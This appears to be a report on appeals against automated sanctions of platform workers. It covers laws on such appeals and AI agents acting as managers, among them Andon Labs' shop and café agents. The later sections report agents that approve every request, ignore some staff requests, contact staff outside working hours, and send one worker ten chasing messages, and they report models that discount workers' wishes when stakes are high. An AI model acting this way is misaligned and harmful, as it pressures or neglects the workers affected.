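A well-run operator should already have the evidence the judges asked for. For each case, it can log who reviewed it, what the reviewer opened, what the worker said and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed with the software. It can also test reviewers by mixing a few old sanctions that it knows were wrong into their queue. If a reviewer approves eight of ten wrongful sanctions, the human review is symbolic, however well trained the reviewer is.

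Uber gave a similar answer in Seattle. The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* covers research that included focus groups with 16 drivers. Many of them had lost access over complaints that the study described as fabricated, retaliatory or racially motivated. Uber replied that it had "a rigorous evaluation process, controlled by humans". Both accounts could be true, because a conscientious employee who reads only the passenger's complaint will often believe it.

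### How many mistakes an appeal corrects

Suppose an operator imposes 1,000 sanctions in a year and 50 of them are wrong. Thirty per cent of the people sanctioned wrongly appeal, as do 4 per cent of the others, out of hope or because they disagree with the decision. The reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong sanctions she reviews and never reverses a correct one.

| | Wrongly sanctioned | Rightly sanctioned | Total |
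|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 15 | 38 | 53 |
| Reversed | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Sanctions that stand | 38 | 950 | 988 |

Although the reviewer is good at her job, 38 of the 50 mistakes remain uncorrected. She missed three, and the people affected by the other 35 never appealed, perhaps because they couldn't find the button, didn't think it would help or had already left for a competitor.

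The operator will probably publish the reversal rate, which is 12 out of 53, or 23 per cent. This number is hard to interpret because it measures neither the share of sanctions that are wrong (5 per cent) nor the share of mistakes that appeals fix (24 per cent, which is close only by coincidence). It also moves in the wrong direction when the procedure improves, as the next table shows. The sanctions and the reviewer are the same in every row, and only the difficulty of appealing changes.

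| How hard it is to appeal | Appeals by wrongly sanctioned people | Appeals by others | Reversed | Reversal rate | Mistakes that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: a long form and many documents | 5 | 5 | 4 | 40% | 46 |
| As in the first example | 15 | 38 | 12 | 23% | 38 |
| Easy: one tap on the notice | 30 | 190 | 24 | 11% | 26 |

An operator could lower its reversal rate by making appeals easy, which would be good, or by the harmful method of telling reviewers to reject more of them. A journalist who saw the rate fall from 23 to 11 per cent couldn't tell which had happened. To find out how many mistakes remain, somebody has to review a random sample of the 947 sanctions that nobody appealed.

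If the same reviewer checks all 1,000 sanctions before they take effect and still catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, she stops 40 of the 50 without anyone having to know their rights or fill in a form. If three of the other ten people appeal and a second reviewer finds two of the errors, eight mistakes remain.

That comparison overstates how well the early check works, because a reviewer who hasn't heard from the worker has only the data the software used. Ana's reviewer might look at nine slow motorcycle trips and approve the sanction. But appeals corrected only 12 of 50 mistakes, so a check before the sanction does better if it catches more than 24 per cent of them. An operator can also send the notice first, give the worker a few days to reply and have the reviewer read the reply along with the data.

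### Deactivated drivers in Washington State

The closest study of appeals against deactivation concerns ride-hailing drivers in Washington, where state law requires companies to give notice and allow appeals. In *FareShare*, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) worked with the drivers' union, interviewed three of its staff, and then tested software over three months that calculates lost pay.

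A driver who loses access can phone, write to or visit the union's office. A representative, often one who speaks the driver's language, interviews the driver for up to an hour and collects messages and earnings records. The union's lawyers then ask the company for its reasons. Most cases settle, but if one doesn't, a panel that includes a neutral third party chosen by both sides can make a binding decision and award back pay. The company has to show just cause for removing the driver's access.

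*Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) reports that between 2021 and 2023, 80 per cent of the drivers who qualified for representation had their deactivations overturned. Staff told the researchers that the union had got more than 1,400 drivers reinstated and won them more than $3.5 million.

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues treat the 80 per cent as a sign that deactivations are largely arbitrary. It shows that many were wrong, or at least that the companies couldn't defend them. But it can't show that this was true of 80 per cent of all deactivations, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and a resource centre takes on only the cases that qualify. Some companies may also have given in to save the cost of arbitration. Even so, an ordinary error rate of a few per cent would be hard to reconcile with the figure unless very few drivers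 reached the union.

Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* limits appeals to drivers who lose access for three or more consecutive days. Under an agreement with Uber, which the department described in an email announcement, drivers can't appeal a deactivation for assault, harassment, discrimination, driving under the influence or fraud. These are serious accusations, but the exclusion seems to depend on what the company concluded, which is what an innocent driver disputes. Ana's nine slow deliveries would count as fraud, so she couldn't appeal. A better rule would let people appeal every kind of deactivation, and keep them suspended during the appeal if the accusation concerns safety.

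Gathering evidence was a large part of the work. Representatives photographed 12 weeks of earnings from drivers' phones, which took 20 to 25 minutes, and the legal team spent another two to three hours copying the figures into a spreadsheet and adding interest. Some drivers couldn't open the app, so nobody could see what they had earned until the company produced its records late in the dispute. The researchers' software cut the copying to about two minutes. In one case, lawyers used the software's location data to confirm a trip that the company had left out.

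The software wasn't reliable enough to replace the photographs. About a fifth of the 178 accounts that drivers connected failed to load any data, and Uber's warning emails about an unfamiliar location made some drivers afraid they would lose their accounts. A company could remove most of this work by attaching the last 12 weeks of earnings to the deactivation notice.

Elsewhere in the United States, most drivers have no such help. *Driven Out By AI*, a survey of 727 deactivated drivers by the campaign group Action Center on Race and the Economy, describes the appeals process as broken. Because the survey covered only deactivated drivers, it can't show how often companies wrongly deactivate people, but it is consistent with accounts of drivers who receive a short notice and then can't reach anyone.

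### Whether people find appeals fair

Experiments disagree on whether an appeal button makes people accept decisions more readily, as operators sometimes hope. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making*, by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, 267 people judged a fictional loan application process and found it fairer when applicants could contest the decision. Human oversight alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that telling workers "a person checks every decision" may do little for them if they can't reach that person. In their comments, participants wanted both human involvement and quick decisions.

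In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) describe a large online experiment on content moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the forms made the automated decision seem fairer or more trustworthy, or gave people a stronger sense of control. Many of the written appeals went well beyond the single decision. People objected to moderation itself, to leaving it to software, and to the inconsistency of the whole system.

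The two results can be reconciled. In the loan study, people judged a procedure, and an appeal is a visible part of a procedure. In the moderation study, many participants rejected the aims behind the decision, so reviewing one post again couldn't satisfy them. A courier who believes the pay rule is unjust will probably react like those participants, while a courier whose vehicle was recorded incorrectly wants a correction and can get one.

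We can't infer much from either study about how couriers would feel, because nobody in them lost a week's income and a removed post is a smaller loss than a closed account. The nearest evidence from work is second-hand. Union staff in Washington said that drivers value "feeling heard, understood, and respected", and that even someone whose deactivation was justified benefits from learning the reason. Operators should run appeals to correct mistakes and treat any gain in goodwill as a side benefit.

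### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 12, it normally has one month to respond, or up to three in complex cases.

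The word "solely" is the article's weak point. A company can avoid the article by having a person make a real decision, and may try to avoid it by having a person just sign off on the system's decision. The Amsterdam rulings rejected the second approach in that case. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union also held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. An operator that buys fraud scores therefore can't assume that having its own staff sign off takes the scores outside the article.

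Lawmakers have been loosening the rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of the article and allows companies to automate most significant decisions, provided that people can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

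Article 10 of the 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The staff who oversee the system must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Article 11 lets people ask for a review of any decision that software took or supported, not only decisions it took alone. The platform must give a precise written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must also correct it within two weeks or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. In either case, it must take steps to avoid such decisions in future.

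These are the best rules on paper, but few people can use them. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), who cites the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. A directive binds governments, so a courier outside the four countries that met the deadline generally can't enforce Article 11 against a private platform until the national parliament passes a law.

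The ILO's Convention 193 gives platform workers a broader right to an explanation than to a review. Under Article 15, they can ask for a written explanation of any significant automated decision that harms their working arrangements or access to work. They can ask for a review only of decisions about unpaid money, suspension, deactivation or termination, and only "as appropriate". Ana could therefore demand an explanation of why her offers had dried up, but not a review. The convention requires "appropriate human involvement" without defining it. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), employers' representatives had pressed for less prescriptive rules, and negotiators ran out of time to finish the recommendation that would have filled in the details.

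California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies from July 2027. The law forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss someone (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on software, a person must corroborate the result. The employer can't use the result if that person doesn't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employee who is disciplined or dismissed this way gets a written notice naming someone to contact and can ask for a description of the data. In court, the employer has to prove that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the software.

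The law puts the check before the sanction, where the arithmetic suggests it should be. But the reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data the software used, in which case a wrong vehicle entry will appear correct every time. The law also gives the employee no right to appeal and no deadline for an answer. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators narrowed the bill by replacing "worker" with "employee", deleting deactivation from the main provisions and dropping workers' right to sue for damages, so it probably won't help most app-based drivers. Unions still counted it as a victory, since the governor had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, as the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) recalls.

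Seattle's deactivation ordinance has applied since January 2025 to app-based workers other than ride-hailing drivers, whom the state law covers. A company can't deactivate anyone for refusing offers, no matter how many, or because of a low customer rating alone. After an immediate deactivation, it must normally finish its investigation within 14 days. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* advises workers to challenge a deactivation with the company within 90 days. They can sue once the company has responded or 14 days have passed since the challenge. Until June 2027, the city may check only whether the company followed the procedure, not whether its reason was good enough. The ordinance has survived a challenge by Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, in a federal appeals court, according to the office's bulletin on the ruling.

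| Rule | What triggers a review | Who decides | How fast | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A fully automated decision with significant effects, if the person objects | A person at the company | One month, or three in complex cases | The whole EU |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A request about any decision that software took or supported | The platform | Two weeks | Four countries that met the deadline, and others as they adopt it |
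| ILO Convention 193, Article 15 | A request about lost pay, suspension, deactivation or termination | The platform, with "appropriate human involvement" | "Without unreasonable delay" | Nowhere yet |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software, without a request | A person the employer appoints | Before the employer uses the result | California, from July 2027 |
| Seattle ordinance | A worker's challenge to a deactivation | The company, then a court | The worker can sue after the first response or 14 days | Seattle |
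| Washington State law and Uber agreement | A driver's appeal after three or more days without access | The company and the union, then a panel with a neutral member | 30 days for an informal solution, then arbitration | Washington State |

Only the last two rules give the final decision to someone outside the company as part of the ordinary procedure, although workers under the other rules can still go to court or, under the GDPR, to a regulator. Two weeks is quick, but the platform reviews its own decision. Thirty days followed by arbitration is fairer, but at €60 a day a courier loses €1,800 before arbitration begins. An operator can offer both speed and independence by answering within two weeks and paying for an independent second stage.

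### Cost and delay

The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents large software companies, opposed SB 947 in an August 2026 letter. It objected that the bill never defines "primarily". This complaint is fair, and employers and lawyers will spend money finding out what the word means. The Alliance also argued that a single dismissal could fall under several sets of Californian rules with different definitions and different standards of human involvement. This argument is weaker, because SB 947 lets an employer skip most similar notices that other state laws require, and the privacy rules described in the letter already demand a reviewer who understands the software's output, looks at other information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer that trains such a reviewer for one set of rules has done most of the work needed to comply with the other.

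The letter gives no figures for cost or delay, but the earlier example allows a rough estimate. Suppose a check before a sanction takes 15 minutes, an appeal takes two hours and the reviewer costs €30 an hour.

| | Appeals only | Check first, then appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Early checks | None | 1,000, or €7,500 |
| Appeals | 53, or €3,180 | 41, or €2,460 |
| Total cost to the operator | €3,180 | €9,960 |
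| Mistakes that stand | 38 | 8 |

The early checks cost the operator €6,780 more and leave 30 fewer people with a wrongful sanction, or €226 per sanction avoided. A courier who loses her account and needs a month to find other work loses about €1,800, so the checks would be worth the money even if they caught only half of the mistakes. But the operator pays for the checks and doesn't bear the courier's loss, so a company that counts only its own costs will see the checks as a waste. Back pay with interest partly corrects this by making the company bear the loss when someone wins an appeal.

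Delay is a more serious objection for some decisions than for others. A dinner order can't wait for a 15-minute check, which is one reason to keep individual offers out of this procedure and let people refuse them freely. Closing an account can usually wait a day, though a courier who is stealing meals may take a few more in that time. The reviewer will also clear some people who deserved a sanction. If she wrongly cleared 2 per cent of the 950, that would be 19 people. For slow deliveries or missed shifts, an operator can accept those errors and review the person again if the problem continues. It can't accept them in cases of alleged violence, so it should suspend the person first, keep paying them in the meantime and give the case to its most experienced reviewer the same day.

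## Language models as managers

Few people have worked under a language model for long. The most complete record comes from two businesses that Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up in San Francisco, set up to see how models behave as managers.

### Luna's shop and Mona's café

Both businesses are run by agents, which are language models that can use tools such as an email account or a bank card without a person approving each step. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff after phone interviews of 5 to 15 minutes. A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Both started in April 2026.

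Andon Labs, rather than either agent, is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which it added "For now." Luna's staff could therefore ignore the agent more safely than most employees can ignore a manager.

Reports differ on which model Luna used when it recommended dismissing an employee in August. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names the larger Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the screen on the shop's counter displayed the name Claude Fable 5.2. Luna's behavior in the spring and summer may therefore not predict its behavior now.

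### Twenty-six requests for leave

Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the lab's post of 14 August, gives the fullest account of how the agents treated staff. Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received.

A shop employee asked for the next day off to attend a friend's graduation. Luna asked the other employees whether they could swap, but nobody could. The employee then thought it would be better to come in, but Luna insisted that the employee go to the graduation, and the shop stayed closed for a day.

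This cost less than it sounds. According to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, the shop had about $25,000 in sales in its first four months or so, or roughly $200 a day. Luna's computing bill over the same period was about $26,000. A human owner might well give up $200 to keep a good employee happy.

The bigger worry is that the manager seems to have approved requests regardless of the circumstances. Twenty-six approvals can't prove this, because a manager that refused one request in ten would still approve 26 in a row about 6 per cent of the time. But a manager that closes the shop against the employee's advice probably refuses few requests.

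The count may also leave out requests that never got an answer. In Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations*, a barista at the Stockholm café complained that Mona overlooked his requests for time off and often contacted him outside working hours. The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists the same two problems. An operator should count an unanswered request as a refusal, because it has the same effect on somebody who needs to book a train.

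Another employee was saving for a car and asked to work every day in May. Luna asked a few questions and agreed. People at Andon Labs cancelled the arrangement because the law forbids it, according to Huxiu. California's rule is slightly less strict, because the state's Supreme Court held in 2017 that employees may choose to work a seventh day if they know about their right to rest and the employer stays neutral. Even so, no shop should let a chatbot take the risk of scheduling someone for a month without a day off.

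The lab replayed this request with other models. The model refused in about two thirds of 21 runs, mainly on the grounds that the employee would be exhausted, not on legal grounds. That is a decent reason, but an employee who insists that she feels fine could persuade the model to drop it. A rota program with a rule against seven shifts in a row would block the schedule whatever she said, and the operator can add that rule in a minute.

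### The dismissal

Before hiring anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, when nobody else was working, the shop opened 68 minutes late, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Luna typically replied with something like "no worries".

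Luna had lost track of its handbook. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to store its notes and look them up, and nothing had prompted Luna to look up the handbook. Eventually people at Andon Labs told it to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit".

Luna found the handbook and, by Huxiu's account, proposed a verbal warning. People at the lab replied that they had already spoken to the employee several times and given one formal warning. Luna then gathered the full record of the employee's lateness, unanswered messages, unfinished tasks and $23 of snacks bought on the company card after Luna withdrew its permission. It recommended dismissing the employee in a short, respectful conversation in person, which it left to a human.

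Reports disagree on whether Luna had warned the employee before that. The Next Web reports months of "progressive warnings" and additional training, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* gives a similar account. Huxiu reports that Luna's staff arrived late 27 times in all and that Luna never sent any of them a formal warning. TechFeed adds that Luna formally recorded 6 of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. These accounts are consistent if Luna sent informal reminders and the only formal warning came from people at the lab. That would matter because the handbook required a warning first, and Luna was about to issue one until it learned that somebody else already had.

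Andon Labs then gave the same case to other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, and weaker ones hesitated more, according to The Star. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, thought a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier.

It is hard to call this firing a decision by software, because people noticed the problem, asked a leading question, supplied the missing warning, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026) suspects in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the humans led Luna to its conclusion, and regards the shop mainly as marketing for the lab. California's SB 947 will require a person to corroborate discipline that rests primarily on software, but a reviewer who has already steered the software towards an answer adds little by confirming it.

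Neither Huxiu nor The Next Web mentions anyone asking the employee why they were late. Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts could have been due to a changed bus timetable, a sick parent or indifference to an AI manager. The evidence might have justified the dismissal in any of these cases, but only a conversation with the employee could have shown which it was, and it should have happened in the first month.

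Luna was as generous to applicants as to staff. Its preferred candidate for the vacancy had missed the first interview and submitted a CV that listed more than fifteen jobs in one block of text. People at the lab talked Luna out of hiring the candidate. All 21 replays with other models also ended in a recommendation to hire, and in 15 of them the model treated the muddled CV as a sign of experience.

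### When staff refused the model

The staff said no to the agents fairly often. Luna's plan for the shop had no price tags, so customers would have had to phone it about every price. Schäfer reports that the employees put up tags anyway and that Luna went on setting the prices. In Stockholm, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. According to the lab's post, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later displayed Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

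These people knew things the model didn't, and the businesses benefited because they spoke up or acted without permission. Nobody seems to have suffered for it. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), an employee described the work as "the easiest job I've ever had", under a boss who was "a damn near non-entity".

In a different kind of refusal, the employee whom Luna later recommended dismissing announced another trip to the shops, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to mind the store. Leaving a shop unattended is a fair reason for a manager to step in. But Luna did little about such incidents when they happened, then used months of them in one recommendation. Refusing had no consequences for the employee for a long time, and then it contributed to the loss of their job. An operator can avoid this by telling people at the time which refusals it intends to hold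 against them, and by ignoring the rest.

### How much weight models give to what people enjoy

Luna had one set of instructions and a handful of staff. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison on a narrower question, whether a manager should give a task to the person who would enjoy it or to the person who does it best. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, they asked 800 people recruited online and 21 language models to play the manager.

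For each project, the manager learned how accurate an AI system and a human worker were likely to be, and how much the worker would enjoy the task compared with what they would otherwise be doing, on a scale that ran up to 100 points and below zero for unwelcome tasks. The manager then gave the project to one or the other. The researchers fitted the choices to this formula, where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

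Pr(human gets the task) = σ(a + b × accuracy gap + c × enjoyment)

The accuracy gap is the human's expected accuracy minus the AI's. Dividing *b* by *c* gives an exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points that make up for one point of accuracy. For the first 200 people, who didn't know how important each project was, the rate was 3.46. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the worker's enjoyment of the task had to reach about 35 points before people tended to let the worker do it.

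People gave more weight to sparing somebody an unpleasant task than to granting a pleasant one. They treated one point of accuracy as equal to 3.01 points of dislike or 4.05 points of enjoyment. The other 600 people also learned whether a project's stakes were low, medium or high, and they gave enjoyment less weight as the stakes rose.

| Stakes | Enjoyment points per point of accuracy | Enjoyment needed if the AI is 10 points more accurate |
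|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 30 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 40 |
| High | 6.11 | 61 |

Most models also gave enjoyment some weight, but they differed widely. With the stakes unstated, 13 of the 21 had rates significantly different from people's, and 8 of those 13 gave accuracy more weight than people did, with rates from about 4 to 25. The stakes also affected the models' choices much more than people's. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 gave enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave accuracy more weight, and 11 had a rate above 20, so for those 11 enjoyment practically never outweighed accuracy in this experiment.

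Suppose a worker is 10 points more accurate than the AI at a task but dislikes it by 80 points. Even at high stakes, the average person would give the task to the AI, because 61 points of dislike are enough to outweigh the worker's accuracy advantage. A model that needs more than 20 points of dislike to outweigh each point of accuracy would need more than 200 here, more than the scale allows, so it would give the task to the worker. A model that normally considers what workers dislike may disregard it if an operator writes "every shift is critical" into its instructions.

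Nine of the ten models whose reasoning the researchers could measure also reasoned less when the stakes were high than when they were low. The choice was apparently easier for these models at high stakes, although a worker who dreads the task might want them to reason more in those cases.

The experiment was hypothetical, and it set a person against a machine, whereas a rota sets Tom against Priya. The workers also had no way to refuse, since the model was given their feelings as a number in its instructions. The experiment doesn't show what a model does after someone turns down a task, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model as obliging as Luna will stay that way when the operator raises the stakes.

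### Agents that hire strangers

Luna's staff could complain to the people at Andon Labs. Workers on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, have a harder time knowing whom to complain to. They list their city, skills and hourly rate, and AI agents search the list or post paid tasks in the physical world, such as collecting a parcel.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired magazine, signed up that month and took on a $110 task to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office. When he realised that the delivery was publicity for a start-up, he stopped answering. The agent sent him ten messages in under 24 hours, as often as every half hour, and then emailed his work address.

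Rogers had accepted the job, so he owed the agent a short notice that he was dropping out. One reminder would have been reasonable, but ten were too many. A human client would probably have stopped earlier, from embarrassment or because chasing somebody takes time. An agent has neither reason to stop, so it can keep sending reminders unless its owner sets a limit.

Three parties could answer a complaint about such an agent: the operator (the person or company that set it up), the website, and the developer that trained the model. The operator should answer first because it chose the goal and pays for the work. But the worker may know only the agent's name, so the website should refuse tasks from any agent whose operator it can't identify, show a human contact on each task, and hold the payment while the two sides disagree. The developer is too removed from the work to settle a dispute over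 $110, although it can train its models to nag less.

The law doesn't yet clearly assign this duty to anyone. The EU's Platform Work Directive applies to companies that organise the work, and its recitals exclude sites that only let people advertise their services. A site that lists people for AI agents to choose from could claim this exclusion, and the agents' owners could claim to be ordinary customers.

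### What the developers' own documents cover

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave. Both are mainly about the people a model serves, and a worker who gets shifts from a model isn't clearly one of them.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude acts for Anthropic, the business that deploys it and its users. Anyone else is a "non-principal", whose instructions Claude treats as information, not orders. Claude still owes non-principals decency and care. When it negotiates for somebody, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. It should basically never lie to anyone, and it shouldn't influence people by exploiting their weaknesses.

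The constitution also lists protections that no business can remove, among them a ban on manipulating people through false urgency, exploited emotions or threats. An employee who declines a shift needs this protection, but Anthropic wrote the list for users. Tom may well count as a user if he types into the shop's own chat window, but if the model reads his email, he is more likely a non-principal and has to rely on the general rules about honesty and manipulation. He should have the same protection however the software is set up.

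Treating an employee as a user also has a drawback. A model learns to help its users get what they want, which may be partly why Luna approved every request. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an operator could do so by telling the model plainly that it directs employees, should weigh their wishes, and may decline their requests.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood at the end of 2025, gives priority to OpenAI's instructions, then to those of the developer who builds the product, then to the user's. Text that reaches the model through a tool, such as an incoming email, has no authority by default. If an employee emails "I won't be in on Saturday", the model therefore shouldn't read it as an order to change the rota. That is sensible as long as the model still takes into account that the employee will be absent. The rules against misleading people and steering them towards a hidden agenda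 mostly concern the user. For everyone else, including this employee, the Spec relies on broader commitments, such as not allowing the models to be used for manipulation that undermines human autonomy.

Neither document settles how often a model may ask again, whether a refusal may affect the next assignment, whether a model may discipline anyone, or who should hear complaints, so the operator has to write those rules.

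### What a model should do when somebody says no

The grounds for accepting refusals are the same when the manager is a language model. But the model can ask endlessly, write persuasively and misread a sentence. The following procedure deals with those three risks.

1. **Acknowledge the refusal at once.** The first sentence should make clear what happens now, for example "I won't put you down for tonight." If the model can't release the person, because the task falls within agreed hours, it should name the manager who can.
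2. **Ask at most one question.** It can clear up what the person meant or offer something different, but the model shouldn't ask for a reason where none is needed. If somebody reports danger, the model asks nothing, stops sending people there and alerts a person.
3. **Offer only alternatives that it can deliver**, such as a swap, a shorter shift or another day. "None of these" must be as easy to choose as the others.
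4. **Don't push.** The model shouldn't appeal to guilt, mention what colleagues will think, hint at consequences or describe a shortage that it hasn't checked. It should write only during hours when the person has agreed to be reachable.
5. **Record what happened**: the offer, the answer, and whether it was a refusal, a report of danger or a dispute. Health details stay out of the record unless the person wants somebody to act on them.
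6. **Pass any sanction to a named person.** The model may report a pattern, but it can't cut hours, withhold pay or issue a formal warning.

The limit of one question matters because agreement after repeated requests is poor evidence that someone is willing. Suppose somebody who would rather stay at home has a 30 per cent chance of giving in to each request. After four requests, the chance that they have given in and appear on the rota as a volunteer is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, even though they would still rather stay at home.

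An operator can write all six rules into the model's instructions, but the model may lose track of them, as Luna did with a handbook it had written itself. The most important rules should therefore be enforced outside the model. If the messaging program blocks a second request about the same shift, the model can't keep asking. If the model has no access to payroll, it can't dock anyone's pay, even if it concludes that they deserve it.

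### Tom's knee

Suppose it is two o'clock on a Friday. Lena has gone home ill, and the shop needs a second person from five to nine. Tom has the day off, so these would be extra hours. The model writes to him, "Lena is ill. Could you work from five to nine tonight, at the extra-hours rate? It's fine to say no."

Tom answers, "I'd rather not, my knee is playing up." The model doesn't need to guess what he means. It asks only one question in its reply: "Understood, I won't put you down for tonight. Would you like anything changed next week, such as a swap or a seated shift at the till?"

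"No, next week is fine," Tom writes. "But why is it always me?"

He is now also disputing how the model chooses whom to ask, and the model has to treat that separately from his refusal. It checks its records and answers, "I asked you first on four of the last six Fridays because the rota lists you as free on Friday evenings. You can change that in your settings. Marta decides the order in which I ask people, so I've sent her your question, and she'll reply by Tuesday."

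The log now contains a declined extra shift and a dispute for Marta, the shop's human manager, but it doesn't mention Tom's knee. The model asks Priya and Omar, and when both decline, it tells Marta at four o'clock that nobody is available. She can come in herself, run the evening with one person or close early. The model doesn't go back to Tom to tell him that everyone else has said no, although that would be true and might change his mind.

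Two small changes would have spoiled the exchange. If the model had answered, "We're really counting on you, we'll have to close otherwise," before asking anyone else, it would have invented an emergency. If it had told Tom to rest his knee and taken him off the rota for all of next week, as Luna might have done, he would have lost a week's wages he never offered to give up.

### Pressing too hard and granting everything

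In the trials so far, models have mostly given in to employees' requests. This harms other people too. When one employee gets every day off, colleagues cover the shifts or the shop closes, and the people who ask most often gain the most. Models are also easy to persuade. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, staff talked an agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss, according to The Next Web.

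Giving in to an employee can even harm that employee. The one Luna recommended dismissing was on time for only 6 of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift. If the first three late arrivals fell within 30 days, the handbook called for a written warning at that point, which would have left at least 14 shifts to improve. Instead, the employee got a string of friendly replies and then lost the job.

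Pressing is worse in one important respect, because the operator can't see it. A closed shop reduces the day's takings, and somebody will ask why. But when a person gives in after the fourth message, the shift is filled and the log seems to show a helpful employee and a competent model. The harm also falls on those who find it hardest to say no, and they are unlikely to report it.

An operator should therefore let the model err towards accepting refusals, but put firm limits on what it can grant. The model can accept any refusal of extra hours by itself, and approve leave when somebody has agreed to cover. When approval would close the shop, break a rule on rest or take away a colleague's day off, a person should decide within a day, so that the request doesn't disappear as one apparently did in Stockholm. The attendance rule can work the same way, with a program that counts late arrivals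 and alerts the manager at the third.

The strongest objection to these measures is that they give the dull, difficult parts of management back to people, when the point of buying the system was to save their time. That is partly true for a shop with four employees. But only one of the 26 leave requests in the trials reportedly closed a business, so a person would have had to look at few of them.

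An operator also can't rely on a model to treat workers mildly. Petersson warned that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", although he told reporters that Luna hadn't behaved that way. In the lab's replays, the stronger models were more willing to dismiss the employee than the weaker ones, and in the experiment by Collins and colleagues, most models stopped considering workers' enjoyment once the stakes were high. Andon Labs has changed the model behind Luna at least once in eight months. A cap on messages and a rest rule in the rota program work the same way when the model changes.

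## Auditing the system and changing its rules

Somebody has to check that the cap on messages meant to protect Tom works, and that the operator keeps its other promises about refusals and appeals. An app can display "No penalty for declining" while the dispatch program sends less work to couriers who decline, and the operator's staff may not know. The operator needs figures that would expose this. Workers also need a way to change a rule that the software applies correctly but that is unfair to them.

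### Five figures to keep

| Figure | How to count it | What should worry the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by reason | Separate declined offers, expired offers, danger reports and cancelled jobs | Many refusals of one kind of job, or no danger reports all winter |
| Offers and earnings after a refusal | Offers and pay per hour online and free to work, over the next hour, day and week | A drop that similar couriers who accepted don't have |
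| Share of sanctions appealed | Appeals divided by sanctions, for each language and length of service | One group hardly ever appeals |
| Time to answer | Days from appeal to decision, including appeals still open | A few people who have waited for months |
| Errors nobody appealed | A new review of randomly chosen decisions | Any error that could affect other people too |

A low number of reports can be as worrying as a high one. If couriers in a hilly city report no icy roads between December and March, they may not have found the danger button, or they may fear being penalised for pressing it. The share of sanctions appealed is also hard to interpret alone, but comparing groups helps. If 20 per cent of sanctioned couriers who use the app in the local language appeal, and only 4 per cent of those who use it in other languages do, the operator should probably translate the appeal form.

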